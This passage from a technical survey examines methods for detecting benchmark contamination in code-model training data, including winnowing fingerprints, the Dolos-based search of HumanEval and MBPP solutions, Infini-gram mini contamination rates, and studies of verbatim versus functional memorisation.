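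The hashes have only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values. *A Python implementation of the Winnowing (local algorithms for document fingerprinting)*, a small PyPI package, also uses 16-bit hashes, and its developer admits, "I did not know what hash function to use". Hashes of this size are workable for comparing a query with 100 candidates, but in the 1.9 TB index above, which holds about 118 billion fingerprints, each value would occur 1.8 million times on average. With 64-bit hashes, accidental matches would be negligible.

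Long files are again a problem when ranking by Jaccard similarity. A 30-token fragment covered 18% of its source on average, and a 60-token fragment 30%, so most of the sources were fairly short. A function in a file of several thousand lines would be much harder to find with this ranking, and probably also with a vector that summarises the entire file. Dividing files into functions before indexing would help in both cases.

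All the queries came from the snippets, and none was written by a model. A model may reorder statements or combine several sources, but the test includes neither change. Every query also had a true source among the snippets, whereas a contamination check must also handle solutions that are absent from the corpus. Mean reciprocal rank doesn't measure how often the system would return a convincing but false source.

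Gurioli and colleagues partly address this by asking another model to rate the wrong snippets the system returned, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for clearly derived. For 30-token queries, the wrong snippets averaged 2.0, compared with 4.4 for true sources. They conclude that many wrong results are still useful suggestions, but a rating of 2 is closer to unrelated code than to a copy.

### Whether winnowing search takes linear time

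The main argument for the hybrid is speed. Gurioli and colleagues state that winnowing search takes time proportional to the size of the corpus, which makes it impractical for billions of files, while the time for vector search grows only with the logarithm of the corpus size. Their measurements support this for their own implementation, with a fitted curve in which search time grows as the number of snippets to the power 1.06, or almost linearly.

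Their settings explain this result. An inverted index goes straight to the entry for a hash, and the remaining time depends on how many documents that entry lists. With only 65,536 possible entries, the lists grow in proportion to the corpus. Common 5-character strings would produce long lists even with a better hash. The implementation skips hashes that occur in more than 0.5% of documents, but that limit also grows with the corpus, and for a billion documents it allows lists of up to five million.

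With 64-bit hashes and longer k-grams, most lists stay short. In the original paper's sample of web pages, most fingerprints occurred only once. Lists for common idioms would still grow with the corpus. A search could skip any list above a fixed length, but it might then miss a solution with very many copies. Building the index takes linear time, as does computing a vector for every snippet.

Vectors also need more space than fingerprints for short snippets. At four bytes per number, each vector takes 4,096 bytes, so a billion snippets need about 4.1 TB, plus the links the database uses to search them. With k = 25 and w = 16, a 100-token snippet has about nine fingerprints, which take roughly 150 bytes in total. The better reason to use vector search is that it may find restructured code that shares no long run of tokens with the query. Gurioli and colleagues leave that for future work.

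### What developers say they use

Spiesberger and colleagues collected the decontamination methods that developers disclosed for nine models:

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13-grams |
| GPT-4 | Substrings of 50 characters |
| Llama 3 | Exact matching |
| Qwen and Qwen2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams and an unspecified semantic method |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, then further checks on any matches |
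| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matching, substrings and 20-grams |

All of these methods compare text except Gemini's semantic method, for which Google gives no details. None of the developers reports using MinHash for this purpose. Newer releases tend to omit the subject or refer to an older report. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried several of these methods on semantic duplicates, none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

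Developers of code models mostly follow the same practice. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes an n-gram method for the model Mify-Coder, meant to detect both exact copies and rewrites of benchmark content, and reports perfect recall. That recall depends on which rewrites were tested. An n-gram method can find a solution with a few changed words, but unless it normalises the code, it can't match one in which every name has changed.

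Some benchmark authors add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and exclude the file. The blog post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the canary from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, so text containing it probably reached their training data. Even a filter that caught every canary would miss most copied solutions, because someone who pastes a function into their own repository has no reason to include the canary.

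## Benchmark solutions found in open training corpora

In 2024, Riddell and colleagues at Yale used Dolos to search two corpora for the reference solutions to all 164 HumanEval tasks and 500 MBPP tasks. The corpora were the Pile and StarCoderData, a filtered version of The Stack. To save time, they searched only the GitHub part of the Pile, about 95 GB, and the Python part of StarCoderData, about 60 GB.

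Three model families were trained on these corpora: StarCoderBase on StarCoderData, and Pythia and CodeGen-NL on the Pile. All are old, and the best solved only 41.6% of the MBPP tasks. The study is still worth examining because it tests whether a contest-style checker works on this problem.

### How the search worked

The search had two stages. The first moved a window the length of the reference solution through every file, one character at a time. At each step, it used edit distance to score how similar the text in the window was to the solution, with 100 meaning identical. It kept the 500 highest-scoring passages for each task. Riddell and colleagues chose that number partly by inspection. For 95% of the MBPP tasks, the 500th passage from StarCoderData scored below 72, and code with scores that low no longer looked relevant.

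The second stage scored those 500 passages with Dolos. The final score was the higher of the two:

```
score = max(text similarity, Dolos similarity)
```

The Dolos score measures the structure of code, not what the code does, although Riddell and colleagues call it "semantic". Dolos computes the score by winnowing the masked syntax tree, as Maertens and colleagues confirm. *Measuring code similarity* gives the default window as w = 17. With the default k of 23, the guarantee threshold is therefore 39 tokens of the written-out tree.

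Riddell and colleagues do not report their settings. Their perfect matches include `return string.swapcase()` and `return string_.swapcase()`, which are too short to contain a run of 23 tokens even in this bracketed format. They may have used a smaller k, or Dolos may treat very short files differently.

Two of their examples explain why they wanted both scores. In the first, an MBPP task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different:

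| Reference solution | Match in StarCoderData |
|---|---|
| `def test_distinct(data):` | `def is_simple(graph):` |
| `if len(data) == len(set(data)):` | `if len(graph) == len(set(graph)):` |
| `return True` | `return 1.0` |
| `else:` | `else:` |
| `return False;` | `return 0.0` |

The text similarity is 79 and the Dolos similarity is 93. Dolos ignores the new names, and its score is probably below 100 because `True` and `1.0` are different kinds of token.

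The second task asks for the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. These are the opening lines:

| Reference solution | Match in StarCoderData |
|---|---|
| `def get_Min_Squares(n):` | `def getMinSquares(n):` |
| `if n <= 3:` | `# if n <= 3:` |
| `return n;` | `# return n` |
| `res = n` | `# res = n` |
| `for x in range(1,n + 1):` | `# for x in range(1, n+1):` |

Here the text similarity is 91, but the Dolos similarity is 0 because Dolos masks comments. Language models are trained on comments too, so the text score is the right one for detecting contamination. Taking the higher of the two scores keeps the matches found by either method, but it also keeps the false matches of both. *TRACER*, by Di and colleagues, later used this combined score as a baseline.

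### Matches in the two corpora

Riddell and colleagues count a solution as seen if its best match scores 100. They also report how many tasks have a match above 90 or 80:

| Benchmark | Corpus | Score of 100 | Above 90 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | StarCoderData | 18.9% | 39.6% | 63.4% |
| HumanEval | The Pile | 12.2% | 15.9% | 29.9% |
| MBPP | StarCoderData | 20.8% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
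| MBPP | The Pile | 3.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |

Unlike the other corpora, the Pile can't contain a copy of either benchmark, because its contents date from 2020 or earlier and both benchmarks came out in 2021. The code in the Pile that scored 100 for 20 HumanEval tasks was therefore written before the benchmark existed. One of those tasks is to add two numbers, and its solution is `return x + y`.

The Pile is a rough baseline for how often the method finds a perfect match without any leak. StarCoderData's rate of perfect matches is only 6.7 percentage points above that baseline for HumanEval but 17.2 points above it for MBPP, and the larger gap looks much more like real copying. The baseline is imperfect because the Pile's GitHub part mixes many programming languages, while the part of StarCoderData searched was all Python and so offered more chances for a coincidental match.

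The appendix to the study points the same way. It prints one example match for every task with ten or more perfect matches. For MBPP and StarCoderData there are 17 such tasks, and in 14 of them the example computes the same thing as the reference solution, as with these two:

| MBPP reference solution | Perfect match |
|---|---|
| `return n*(2*n - 1)` | `return n * (2*n - 1)` |
| `return bin(n).replace("0b","")` | `return bin(n).replace("0b", "")` |

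The other three are false positives. For instance, `n % 10`, which gives the last digit of `n`, matched `b << 1`, which doubles `b`. Dolos drops operators along with names, so it treats the two expressions as identical.

The HumanEval matches are much less reliable. The printed example does the same job as the benchmark solution in only five or six of the 18 tasks with ten or more perfect matches in StarCoderData. A solution that computes a number sequence matched a fragment that records whether the items in a list are even. A solution that sorts every third item of a list matched one that checks whether the digits of a number are in order. Each printed example is only one of at least ten matches, so better ones may exist for some of these tasks. Even so, 18.9% is probably a considerable overestimate of the share of HumanEval solutions that StarCoderData contained. Riddell and colleagues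 acknowledge false positives but do not estimate how common they are.

### Effect on scores

To see whether the matches mattered, Riddell and colleagues removed the matched tasks and recalculated each model's accuracy on the rest. The table gives the share of tasks solved, in per cent, for the largest model in each family:

| Model | Benchmark | All tasks | Without scores of 100 | Without scores above 90 | Without scores above 80 |
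|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | MBPP | 41.6 | 33.8 | 32.5 | 29.7 |
| Pythia-12B | MBPP | 17.8 | 17.0 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | MBPP | 19.6 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 16.5 |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | HumanEval | 30.5 | 22.6 | 15.2 | 20.0 |
| Pythia-12B | HumanEval | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | HumanEval | 14.6 | 8.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

Every model did worse without the matched tasks. On MBPP, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9 when tasks with a score above 80 were removed, although the models stayed in the same order. StarCoderBase's HumanEval figure in the last column is based on only about 60 remaining tasks, compared with about 115 for the other two models.

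StarCoderBase failed some tasks even though its training corpus, StarCoderData, contained matching solutions. One MBPP task is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. The corpus had at least ten perfect matches for the reference solution, including one with the same function name, `sum_series`, but StarCoderBase added up all the numbers below n. Another task is to find the "closest smaller number" to n, which is n − 1, but StarCoderBase returned the next lower multiple of ten for most inputs. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble connecting the code with the wording of the task.

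### Whether the matched tasks were easier

Another possible explanation for the falls in accuracy is that removing the matched tasks just removed the easy ones. Simple tasks have short, common solutions, which are easier to write and more likely to turn up in a corpus.

Deleting the matching code, retraining the model and comparing the results would have been the cleanest test, but it was too expensive. Riddell and colleagues instead used CodeGen-NL, which had not trained on StarCoderData, as a control. If the tasks found in StarCoderData were simply easier, CodeGen-NL should also do better on them.

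| Model | Benchmark | Tasks with a perfect match in StarCoderData | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | MBPP | 71.2% | 33.8% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | MBPP | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | HumanEval | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | HumanEval | 48.4% | 6.8% |

On MBPP, StarCoderBase solved more than twice as large a share of the matched tasks as of the rest. CodeGen-NL did worse on the matched tasks, so they were not simply easier. The obvious explanation is that StarCoderBase had seen the solutions.

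However, the MBPP task lists may contain an error. Riddell and colleagues report that only two MBPP tasks have a perfect match in both corpora, but their appendix lists three with at least ten perfect matches in each: finding the closest smaller number, finding the smallest number in a list, and counting the true values in a list. Two is also fewer than the 3.7 tasks expected to overlap if both sets were drawn at random, which is strange for functions this common. If the lists for the two corpora were misaligned, CodeGen-NL's low score on the matched tasks would mean little.

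The control is even less conclusive on HumanEval, where CodeGen-NL did far better on the matched tasks. Of the 20 tasks with a perfect match in the Pile, 16 also have one in StarCoderData, so CodeGen-NL's training data included similar code for about half of the 31 tasks in the StarCoderData group.

The published figures allow a partial separation of task difficulty from exposure to matching code. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 tasks matched in StarCoderData and 12 of the 20 matched in the Pile. At most 12 of those 15 solved tasks can be among the 16 matched in both corpora, so the model solved at least 3 of the 15 tasks matched only in StarCoderData (20%). It solved at most 9 of the 129 tasks with no perfect match in either corpus (7%). The numbers are very small, but they suggest that HumanEval's matched tasks were easier even for a model that had not seen the matching code.

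Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between matches and accuracy does not depend on difficulty. Their evidence supports this for MBPP, if the task lists are right, but not for HumanEval.

### Copies the search could miss

The main weakness of the search is that a renamed copy reaches Dolos only if it is among the 500 passages with the highest text similarity. Here is the function `largest_gap` from the beginning with longer names:

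```python
def biggest_step(measurements):
    largest_so_far = 0
    for previous, current in zip(measurements, measurements[1:]):
        largest_so_far = max(largest_so_far, abs(current - previous))
    return largest_so_far
```

After normalisation, the altered version has the same tokens as the original, but its text is 216 characters long instead of 125. A 125-character window starting at `def` ends in the indentation of the fourth line and would probably score well below 72. Unrelated loops with short variable names could easily take all 500 places.

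Even if the copy got through, Dolos would process only part of it. Many of the matches that Riddell and colleagues print break off in the middle of a line or word, so Dolos evidently received only the text in the window.

They compared text first to save computing time, but this was also slow. They estimated that comparing the MBPP solutions with the Python files in StarCoderData would take 520,000 hours of processor time, or 59 years on one processor. An index of normalised fingerprints would avoid most of this work and would find the renamed copy directly. Gurioli and colleagues used a vector search that is less sensitive to names than edit distance, but they did not try it on benchmark solutions.

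The search also left out much of the training data, so it could miss solutions in web pages, in notebooks outside the GitHub part of the Pile, or in other programming languages. Each task had only one reference solution, although a model could learn from any correct one. Riddell and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a minimum, but the HumanEval examples contain so many false positives that the true share could be lower or higher.

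They searched only one of the smaller datasets that developers use after the main training run, the data used to teach the model OctoCoder to follow instructions. No MBPP solution had a match scoring above 80 in that data.

### Exact-text rates from Infini-gram mini

A newer measurement gives very different results. It comes from the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table built with Xu and colleagues' search engine, Infini-gram mini. The table lists the share of benchmark items that are "dirty", meaning that at least 80% of their 50-character strings appear somewhere in the corpus. It covers the Pile, the filtered web collection DCLM-baseline, and six web crawls from 2025.

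| Source and corpus | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, the Pile (GitHub part) | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| Riddell and colleagues, StarCoderData (Python part) | 18.9% | 20.8% |
| Infini-gram mini, the Pile | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Infini-gram mini, DCLM-baseline | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Infini-gram mini, six web crawls | 0.0–0.6% | 1.0–1.8% |

For HumanEval, 0.6% is a single task.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of search text. For question-and-answer benchmarks, Xu and colleagues search for the question, because answers are often too short to identify an item. Riddell and colleagues search only for the answer. They argue that a model never has to write the question, so having seen it is unlikely to help the model write better code. A repository that contains a solution to a HumanEval task but not the task's description would count as a match in their study and as clean in the monitor.

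Both groups searched the Pile, and their results show how much it matters whether a search uses the question or the answer. The HumanEval task descriptions were written after the Pile was compiled in 2020, so a search by question should find 0% of them. A search by answer still finds matches because code such as `return x + y` already existed, so neither figure measures copying from the benchmark.

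The monitor also requires a closer match in wording. An MBPP question may be a single sentence, such as "Write a function to find the closest smaller number than n." Its 59 characters yield three 50-character strings, one starting at each of the first three words. All three must appear in the corpus for the item to count as dirty, because two out of three is only 67%, which is below the threshold. Changing one word in the middle would break all three matches. The question "Write a function to swap two numbers" is too short to yield any strings.

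Differences between the corpora account for another part of the gap. Using the same method on both, Riddell and colleagues found nearly six times as many perfect matches for MBPP in StarCoderData as in the Pile. StarCoderData consists of code from GitHub, where people post solutions, while DCLM-baseline and the crawls consist of general web pages. The two studies didn't apply both methods to StarCoderData, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the corpus.

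The monitor's low rates also exclude partial matches. In the first of the six crawls, Xu and colleagues classed 14 HumanEval tasks (9%), 87 MBPP tasks (17%) and 188 of 880 LiveCodeBench tasks (21%) as "suspicious", meaning that 20% to 80% of their strings appeared in the crawl. They classed no LiveCodeBench tasks as "dirty". Some of these partial matches may be reworded or incomplete copies, but others could be stock phrases from contest problems.

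A dirty item does not always expose a solution. Xu and colleagues had a language model examine the dirty items from all 24 benchmarks in their study, most of which do not involve code. In the first crawl, 58% of these items appeared with the answer in its original form, and 30% had no answer nearby. One SWE-bench task was dirty because a website that records proposed code changes had reproduced the bug report without the fix.

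Rates can change quickly from one crawl to the next. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 0.7% dirty in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after that. The coding benchmarks have not had such a jump, but a low rate in one crawl does not guarantee a low rate in another.

### Later searches and newer models

Later studies have searched for more benchmarks with different methods. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) covers 83 software engineering benchmarks. It uses MinHash and groups similar documents so that only likely pairs need comparing, then identifies the true duplicates among them. On average, 4.8% of items had leaked in Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C and C++, but the rates were much higher for some benchmarks. MinHash easily misses a short function inside a long file, so these figures may be too low for benchmarks like HumanEval.

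*VERINA* (2025), which introduces a benchmark where models write Lean programs together with proofs that they are correct, reports no 10-grams shared between its reference solutions and The Stack, and concludes that there was no risk of direct contamination. However, The Stack dates from 2022, so it could not have contained solutions newly written for a 2025 benchmark, and the search does not show whether more recent corpora contain them.

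*MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle machine-learning contests, uses Dolos to compare each submission with popular published solutions. Any pair with a similarity above 60% is sent to a person for review. No medal-winning submission by the two agents it examined reached that level.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares the code of an agent called Malena with 1,350 human solutions to 30 MLE-bench tasks. It also compares independently written human solutions with each other, which provides a baseline that the search by Riddell and colleagues lacked. The agent's code overlapped much less with the human solutions than those solutions did with one another. At the upper end of the scores, containment was 0.020 for the agent and 0.453 for the human pairs. This is good evidence against close copying, but a thoroughly restructured copy would also score low.

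The open corpora are a poor guide to what the newest models were trained on. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, a prompt with three solved examples followed by HumanEval task 66. MiMo-V2.5-Base and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base both answered it and then wrote out task 67, a problem about counting fruit in a basket. Nothing in task 66 suggests what comes next, so both models must have learned the benchmark's order from a copy of it. By this study's measure, HumanEval leaks at a rate of 73.8% in MiMo and 96.3% in ERNIE. The general web pages covered by the monitor contain almost none of HumanEval's questions, so the models' copies probably came from code repositories or other training data that outsiders can't search.

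## How often models reproduce code verbatim, renamed or restructured

A plain text search is enough to recognise a verbatim copy, such as the HumanEval task that MiMo and ERNIE wrote out. Normalised fingerprints help detect renamed copies but not thoroughly restructured ones, so their value depends on how often models produce each kind. The best evidence on this comes from open models, because researchers can study their training data and earlier versions.

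### A reference model that had not seen the code

Meeus and colleagues, at Meta and Imperial College London, published the most direct test in June 2026. They tested for counterfactual memorisation by comparing a target model with a reference model that had not trained on a given function. Their main target was the open model OLMo-3-32B after a late stage of training on the Dolmino corpus, and the reference was the same model before that stage. They made similar comparisons for OLMo-3-7B, StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B.

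The functions came from the targets' training data and were 10 to 50 lines long. A language model first selected those with logic that an owner might want to keep secret, such as pricing rules, and 7% to 10% passed. It was instructed to reject textbook algorithms, coursework and contest solutions, the code most like a benchmark task, but some got through. The printed examples include a puzzle from Advent of Code 2016 and an exercise from the practice site Codewars about giving change for cinema tickets.

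Each model received a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but not the docstring. It then wrote the rest, always choosing the most probable next token.

Meeus and colleagues measured textual similarity with BLEU and called an output near-verbatim if it scored at least 0.75. To compare behaviour, they had a coding agent run the original function and the models' versions on ten inputs. The agent recorded everything that another program could observe, including return values, errors, changed objects and files. Two functions counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 80% of the inputs. An agent was necessary because functions from real projects can rarely run on their own. In one Python set, the agent could test 90.2% of the functions, while the best procedure without an agent could test only 12.8%.

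They call a function functionally memorised if the target model's version is equivalent to the original but has a BLEU score below 0.75, and the reference model's version is not equivalent.

### Near-verbatim and functional rates

Across all the models and languages, 0.3% to 1.0% of functions met the test for near-verbatim memorisation, and 0.3% to 3.4% met the one for functional memorisation. OLMo-3-32B had the highest functional rates, at 3.4% in C and Rust and about half that in Java and Go. In its two Python sets combined, Meeus and colleagues found 65 functions memorised near-verbatim and 210 memorised functionally, so altered copies were about three times as common.

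StarCoder and CrystalCoder, both from 2023, had no such gap. Their functional rates were 0.3% to 0.5%, and their near-verbatim rates were 0.4% to 0.8%. This is possibly because weaker models write fewer working functions. If such a model departs from the text it has memorised, it may also get the logic wrong and so fail the behaviour test.

The two tests mostly flagged different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions flagged on behaviour, and 66.9% of those flagged on text did not behave like the original. These figures imply that about 80% of the flagged functions were flagged only on behaviour, 14% only on text and 7% on both.

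Some of the functions in the 66.9% share only boilerplate or docstrings with the original, but others are almost perfect copies, so the figure is not a rate of false alarms. One training function fetched book ratings from Goodreads, using an access key written into the code. OLMo reproduced it with a BLEU score of 0.88 but put a variable name where the key had been, and its version agreed with the original on none of the inputs. In a simulation of spreading dust, OLMo's version overwrote a value in the last step instead of adding to it, which lowered the agreement to 70%, just under the threshold.

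Comparison with a reference model greatly changes the measured rate of memorisation. In CraneCode, a set of rewritten Python code, OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of the functions near-verbatim, but its earlier version, used as the reference, had already completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% counted as counterfactually memorised. In Rust, the earlier version's near-verbatim rate reached 4.3%. An investigator with only the final model and its training data could easily have mistaken all of these completions for memorised code.

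The comparison is still imperfect, because the earlier version of OLMo had already trained on some of the same code, and the test misses any functions it memorised then. The later stage also included much other data besides the functions under test, which may have made the model better at writing them without having memorised them.

### How many altered copies are only renamed

BLEU compares names as they are written, so some of the "functionally memorised" code could be plain type 2 clones. For two programs of equal length, the score is

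```
BLEU = (p1 · p2 · p3 · p4)^(1/4)
```

where p1 is the share of single tokens in the output that also occur in the original, p2 the share of two-token runs, and so on. The body of `largest_gap` has 34 tokens. The prompt would supply the parameter `nums`, so a model could rename only the local variables:

| Renamed variables | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `best` | 30/34 | 27/33 | 24/32 | 21/31 | 0.78 |
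| `best`, `a` and `b` | 26/34 | 19/33 | 14/32 | 9/31 | 0.49 |

Both versions match the original completely after normalisation, but by the study's threshold the first is near-verbatim and the second has low textual overlap. Dolos would match both, and so should any other tool that masks names.

Meeus and colleagues do not count renamed copies separately, but two of their nine printed examples of functional memorisation are close to the original. StarCoder reproduced a function that turns a password into an encryption key. The two versions differed only in a line that was commented out and the position of one call, and the longest string they shared was about half as long as the function. The BLEU score was 0.23. CrystalCoder reproduced a function that loads passwords and addresses from a file, with a BLEU score of 0.24. Six consecutive assignments differ from the original only in the name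 of the variable that holds the file's contents.

After normalisation, those six assignments form a matching run of at least 36 tokens, long enough to share a fingerprint at k = 25. But any program that copies six settings out of a dictionary contains the same run. The original names, such as `emailPsw` and `vpnPsw`, are better evidence.

The other seven examples involve changes to statements or control flow. In one, the training function looks up discounts in a dictionary, whereas OLMo's version uses a chain of `if` statements. Both apply discounts of 10%, 5% and 0% and a surcharge of 20% for the same four payment methods. These percentages are the only distinctive thing the two programs share, and a normaliser that replaces numbers with `N` would erase them.

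An indirect estimate of how much renaming matters comes from CodeBLEU, a similarity score with one component that compares syntax trees without names. Meeus and colleagues set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the functions that behaved differently. They then measured the percentage of equivalent functions that it found:

| Method | Python (CraneCode) | Python (Stack-Edu) | C | Java | Rust | Go |
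|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 29.2 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| Syntax trees without names | 27.0 | 23.4 | 19.4 | 29.9 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Language model as judge | 60.1 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 26.3 | 41.0 |

Renaming alone probably explains only a small part of what BLEU missed. If most altered copies differed only in their names, the tree comparison should have found far more of them than BLEU did, but it found slightly fewer in two sets and 2 to 8 points more in the other four. Winnowing might do better than either score because it detects long matching runs and does not average over the whole function, but the study did not include Dolos or MOSS.

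### Earlier counts by clone type

Earlier researchers used clone detectors, which sort matches by type, but they had no reference model. Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, trained a small model to fill in missing blocks of two to six statements in Java methods. They then used the tool Simian to search the training data for clones of the model's output.

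Longer outputs were much less likely to be clones of training code. Among outputs of at least two statements, about 10% were type 1 clones, and about 80% were clones of type 1 or 2. Among outputs of at least five statements, the figures were 0.1% and 2.5%.

The 80% is weak evidence of memorisation. With names ignored, two Java statements are likely to match something in a collection of two million methods. The model also got only about 3% of its outputs right, and nearly nine in ten of the type 1 clones were in wrong answers. In one wrong answer, the model inserted a standard template for converting text to a number where the program needed a different check.

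*Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) avoids part of this problem by counting only type 1 clones, on the grounds that verbatim output is stronger evidence. It also warns against counting very short matches such as `a = 1`. This makes coincidental matches rarer but leaves out every altered copy.

In *The Fault in our Stars*, Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues (2024) compared models' output with the HumanEval reference solutions. They generated 20 programs for each task and looked for clones using NiCad, which ignores matches of fewer than five lines. NiCad's count for each clone type includes the stricter types, so the table below subtracts them. Where there were two sampling settings, the table uses the more varied one. The last column gives the estimated share of tasks that the model solves within ten attempts.

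| Model | Type 1 | Type 2 only | Type 3 only | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 7 | 21 | 55% |
| CodeGen-2.5 | 1 | 4 | 16 | about 40% |
| StarCoder | 0 | 1 | 7 | 23% |
| WizardCoder | 0 | 1 | 4 | 24% |
| SantaCoder | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5% |

Altered clones greatly outnumber exact ones here too. For GPT-3.5, 28 of the 32 matches have new names or changed statements. Because GPT-3.5 and CodeGen-2.5 produced the most clones, Siddiq and colleagues conclude that both had trained on HumanEval solutions. But those two models also solved the most tasks, and correct solutions to a small problem tend to look alike, so the clone counts may partly reflect skill.

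As a control, they repeated the test with corrected versions of the prompts, which the models could not have seen in training. They report that these produced no more clones than the originals, but their table shows that GPT-3.5's total rose from 32 to 42. A model evidently does not need to recognise the exact prompt to write something close to the reference solution.

### Reference patches from SWE-bench Verified

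Outsiders have no reference model to compare a closed model against, so the evidence comes from checking its output against reference solutions, as in OpenAI's test on SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, partly because of faulty tasks. It had examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct solutions.

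The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Fingerprints could not have detected this, because the model had memorized a single name and not a passage of code.

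OpenAI then ran its test on GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. The questioning model, GPT-5, received each task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. It could change its questions from turn to turn and write the opening words of the tested model's reply. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and staff read the examples they published.

OpenAI does not say how many patches the models reproduced. It prints one example for each model, and all three patches are short:

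| Model | Reference patch | Code tokens added or removed | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Adds an early return if the username or password is missing | 10 | The same two lines in a different place |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Removes a four-line block and its comment | 43 | The removed code and comment |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Changes the end of two text patterns | 6 | The same change |

GPT-5.2's answer puts the two lines in a different place from the real patch, although OpenAI describes it as the exact patch. The real patch checks for a missing username after Django has also looked for it under another field name. GPT-5.2 puts the check before that lookup, so its version would reject some valid logins. Like the Goodreads function, its answer nearly matches the original text but behaves differently.

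Claude's example is good evidence that the model had memorised code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the solution. The patch only deletes code, which Claude could have learned from any older copy of the library, and the question had already mentioned what the change was meant to stop.

In Gemini's example, the whole change is inside two strings. A normaliser that masks the contents of strings would produce identical tokens before and after the fix. With k = 20, only the code in Claude's example is long enough to have a fingerprint.

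OpenAI pushed each model to recall as much as it could, so the results do not measure how often a model returns a memorised patch during a normal test. They also do not include a ratio of verbatim to altered copies.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model returned a complete patch verbatim. In a later post, OpenAI describes auditing SWE-bench Pro for flawed tasks as well, after leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

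### Why long patches suit fingerprints better

If a model remembers a long patch imperfectly, it may still return long stretches of it unchanged. A ten-line function has much less room for this. Suppose that a model's version differs from the training code in 10% of its normalised tokens, at random positions. With k = 25 and w = 16, winnowing is certain to find a shared run of 40 tokens, and the chance that any given run of that length survives is

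```
0.9^40 = 1.5%
```

The price program used earlier has ten lines and 75 tokens. A run of 40 tokens could start in 36 places, but these runs overlap so much that the chance of at least one surviving is only about 7%. For a 100-line patch with 750 tokens, it is about 68%. Real edits tend to cluster, which leaves longer runs intact in both, but the patch is still more likely to keep a run of 40.

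In the search experiment by Gurioli and colleagues, winnowing also ranked the true source much higher for longer fragments. Siddiq and colleagues report that HumanEval reference solutions average only 54 tokens and that the longest has 240.

A long match is less likely than a short one to be a coincidence, and a long patch usually contains more project-specific names and comments to check. The comparison should cover only the lines that the patch adds, because a model fixing a bug can see the surrounding file and may legitimately repeat parts of it. Even the added lines may match without memorisation, since the project's existing functions and conventions make independent fixes more alike.

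### Which kinds of code come back altered

When OLMo-3-32B reproduced functions it had memorised late in training, it usually altered them. Functional memorisation was three to four times as common as near-verbatim memorisation, and most of the altered copies seem to differ from the originals in more than their names. StarCoder and CrystalCoder did not usually alter the code they had memorised. For code of only two or three statements, asking whether a model altered memorised code has little meaning, because almost any output matches something.

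Duplication probably affects which form a model returns. Meeus and colleagues counted near-identical copies of each Python function in OLMo's late training data. The average was 4.8 copies for functions that OLMo reproduced near-verbatim, 0.9 for those it reproduced only in behaviour, and 0.2 for the rest. The functions it reproduced only in behaviour had the most semantic duplicates. Models are therefore more likely to return text verbatim when many people have copied it exactly, which fits the HumanEval task that MiMo and ERNIE wrote out and the patches from Django, a popular project.

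A model could reproduce a benchmark solution verbatim or in altered form, since people post both exact copies of the reference solution and their own answers. The available studies do not show which is more common. Meeus and colleagues tried to exclude this kind of code, and Siddiq and colleagues had no reference model to separate memorised solutions from ones GPT-3.5 could have written anyway.

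## Restructured solutions and reworded tasks

A solution that uses a different algorithm from the benchmark's own solution may share no run of tokens with it long enough for a k-gram method to match. MBPP task 297, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, [3]]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. In a February 2026 study, revised that November, Spiesberger and colleagues found a second solution to this task in Olmo 3's training data. A co-author's web version, *soft contamination*, shows both solutions.

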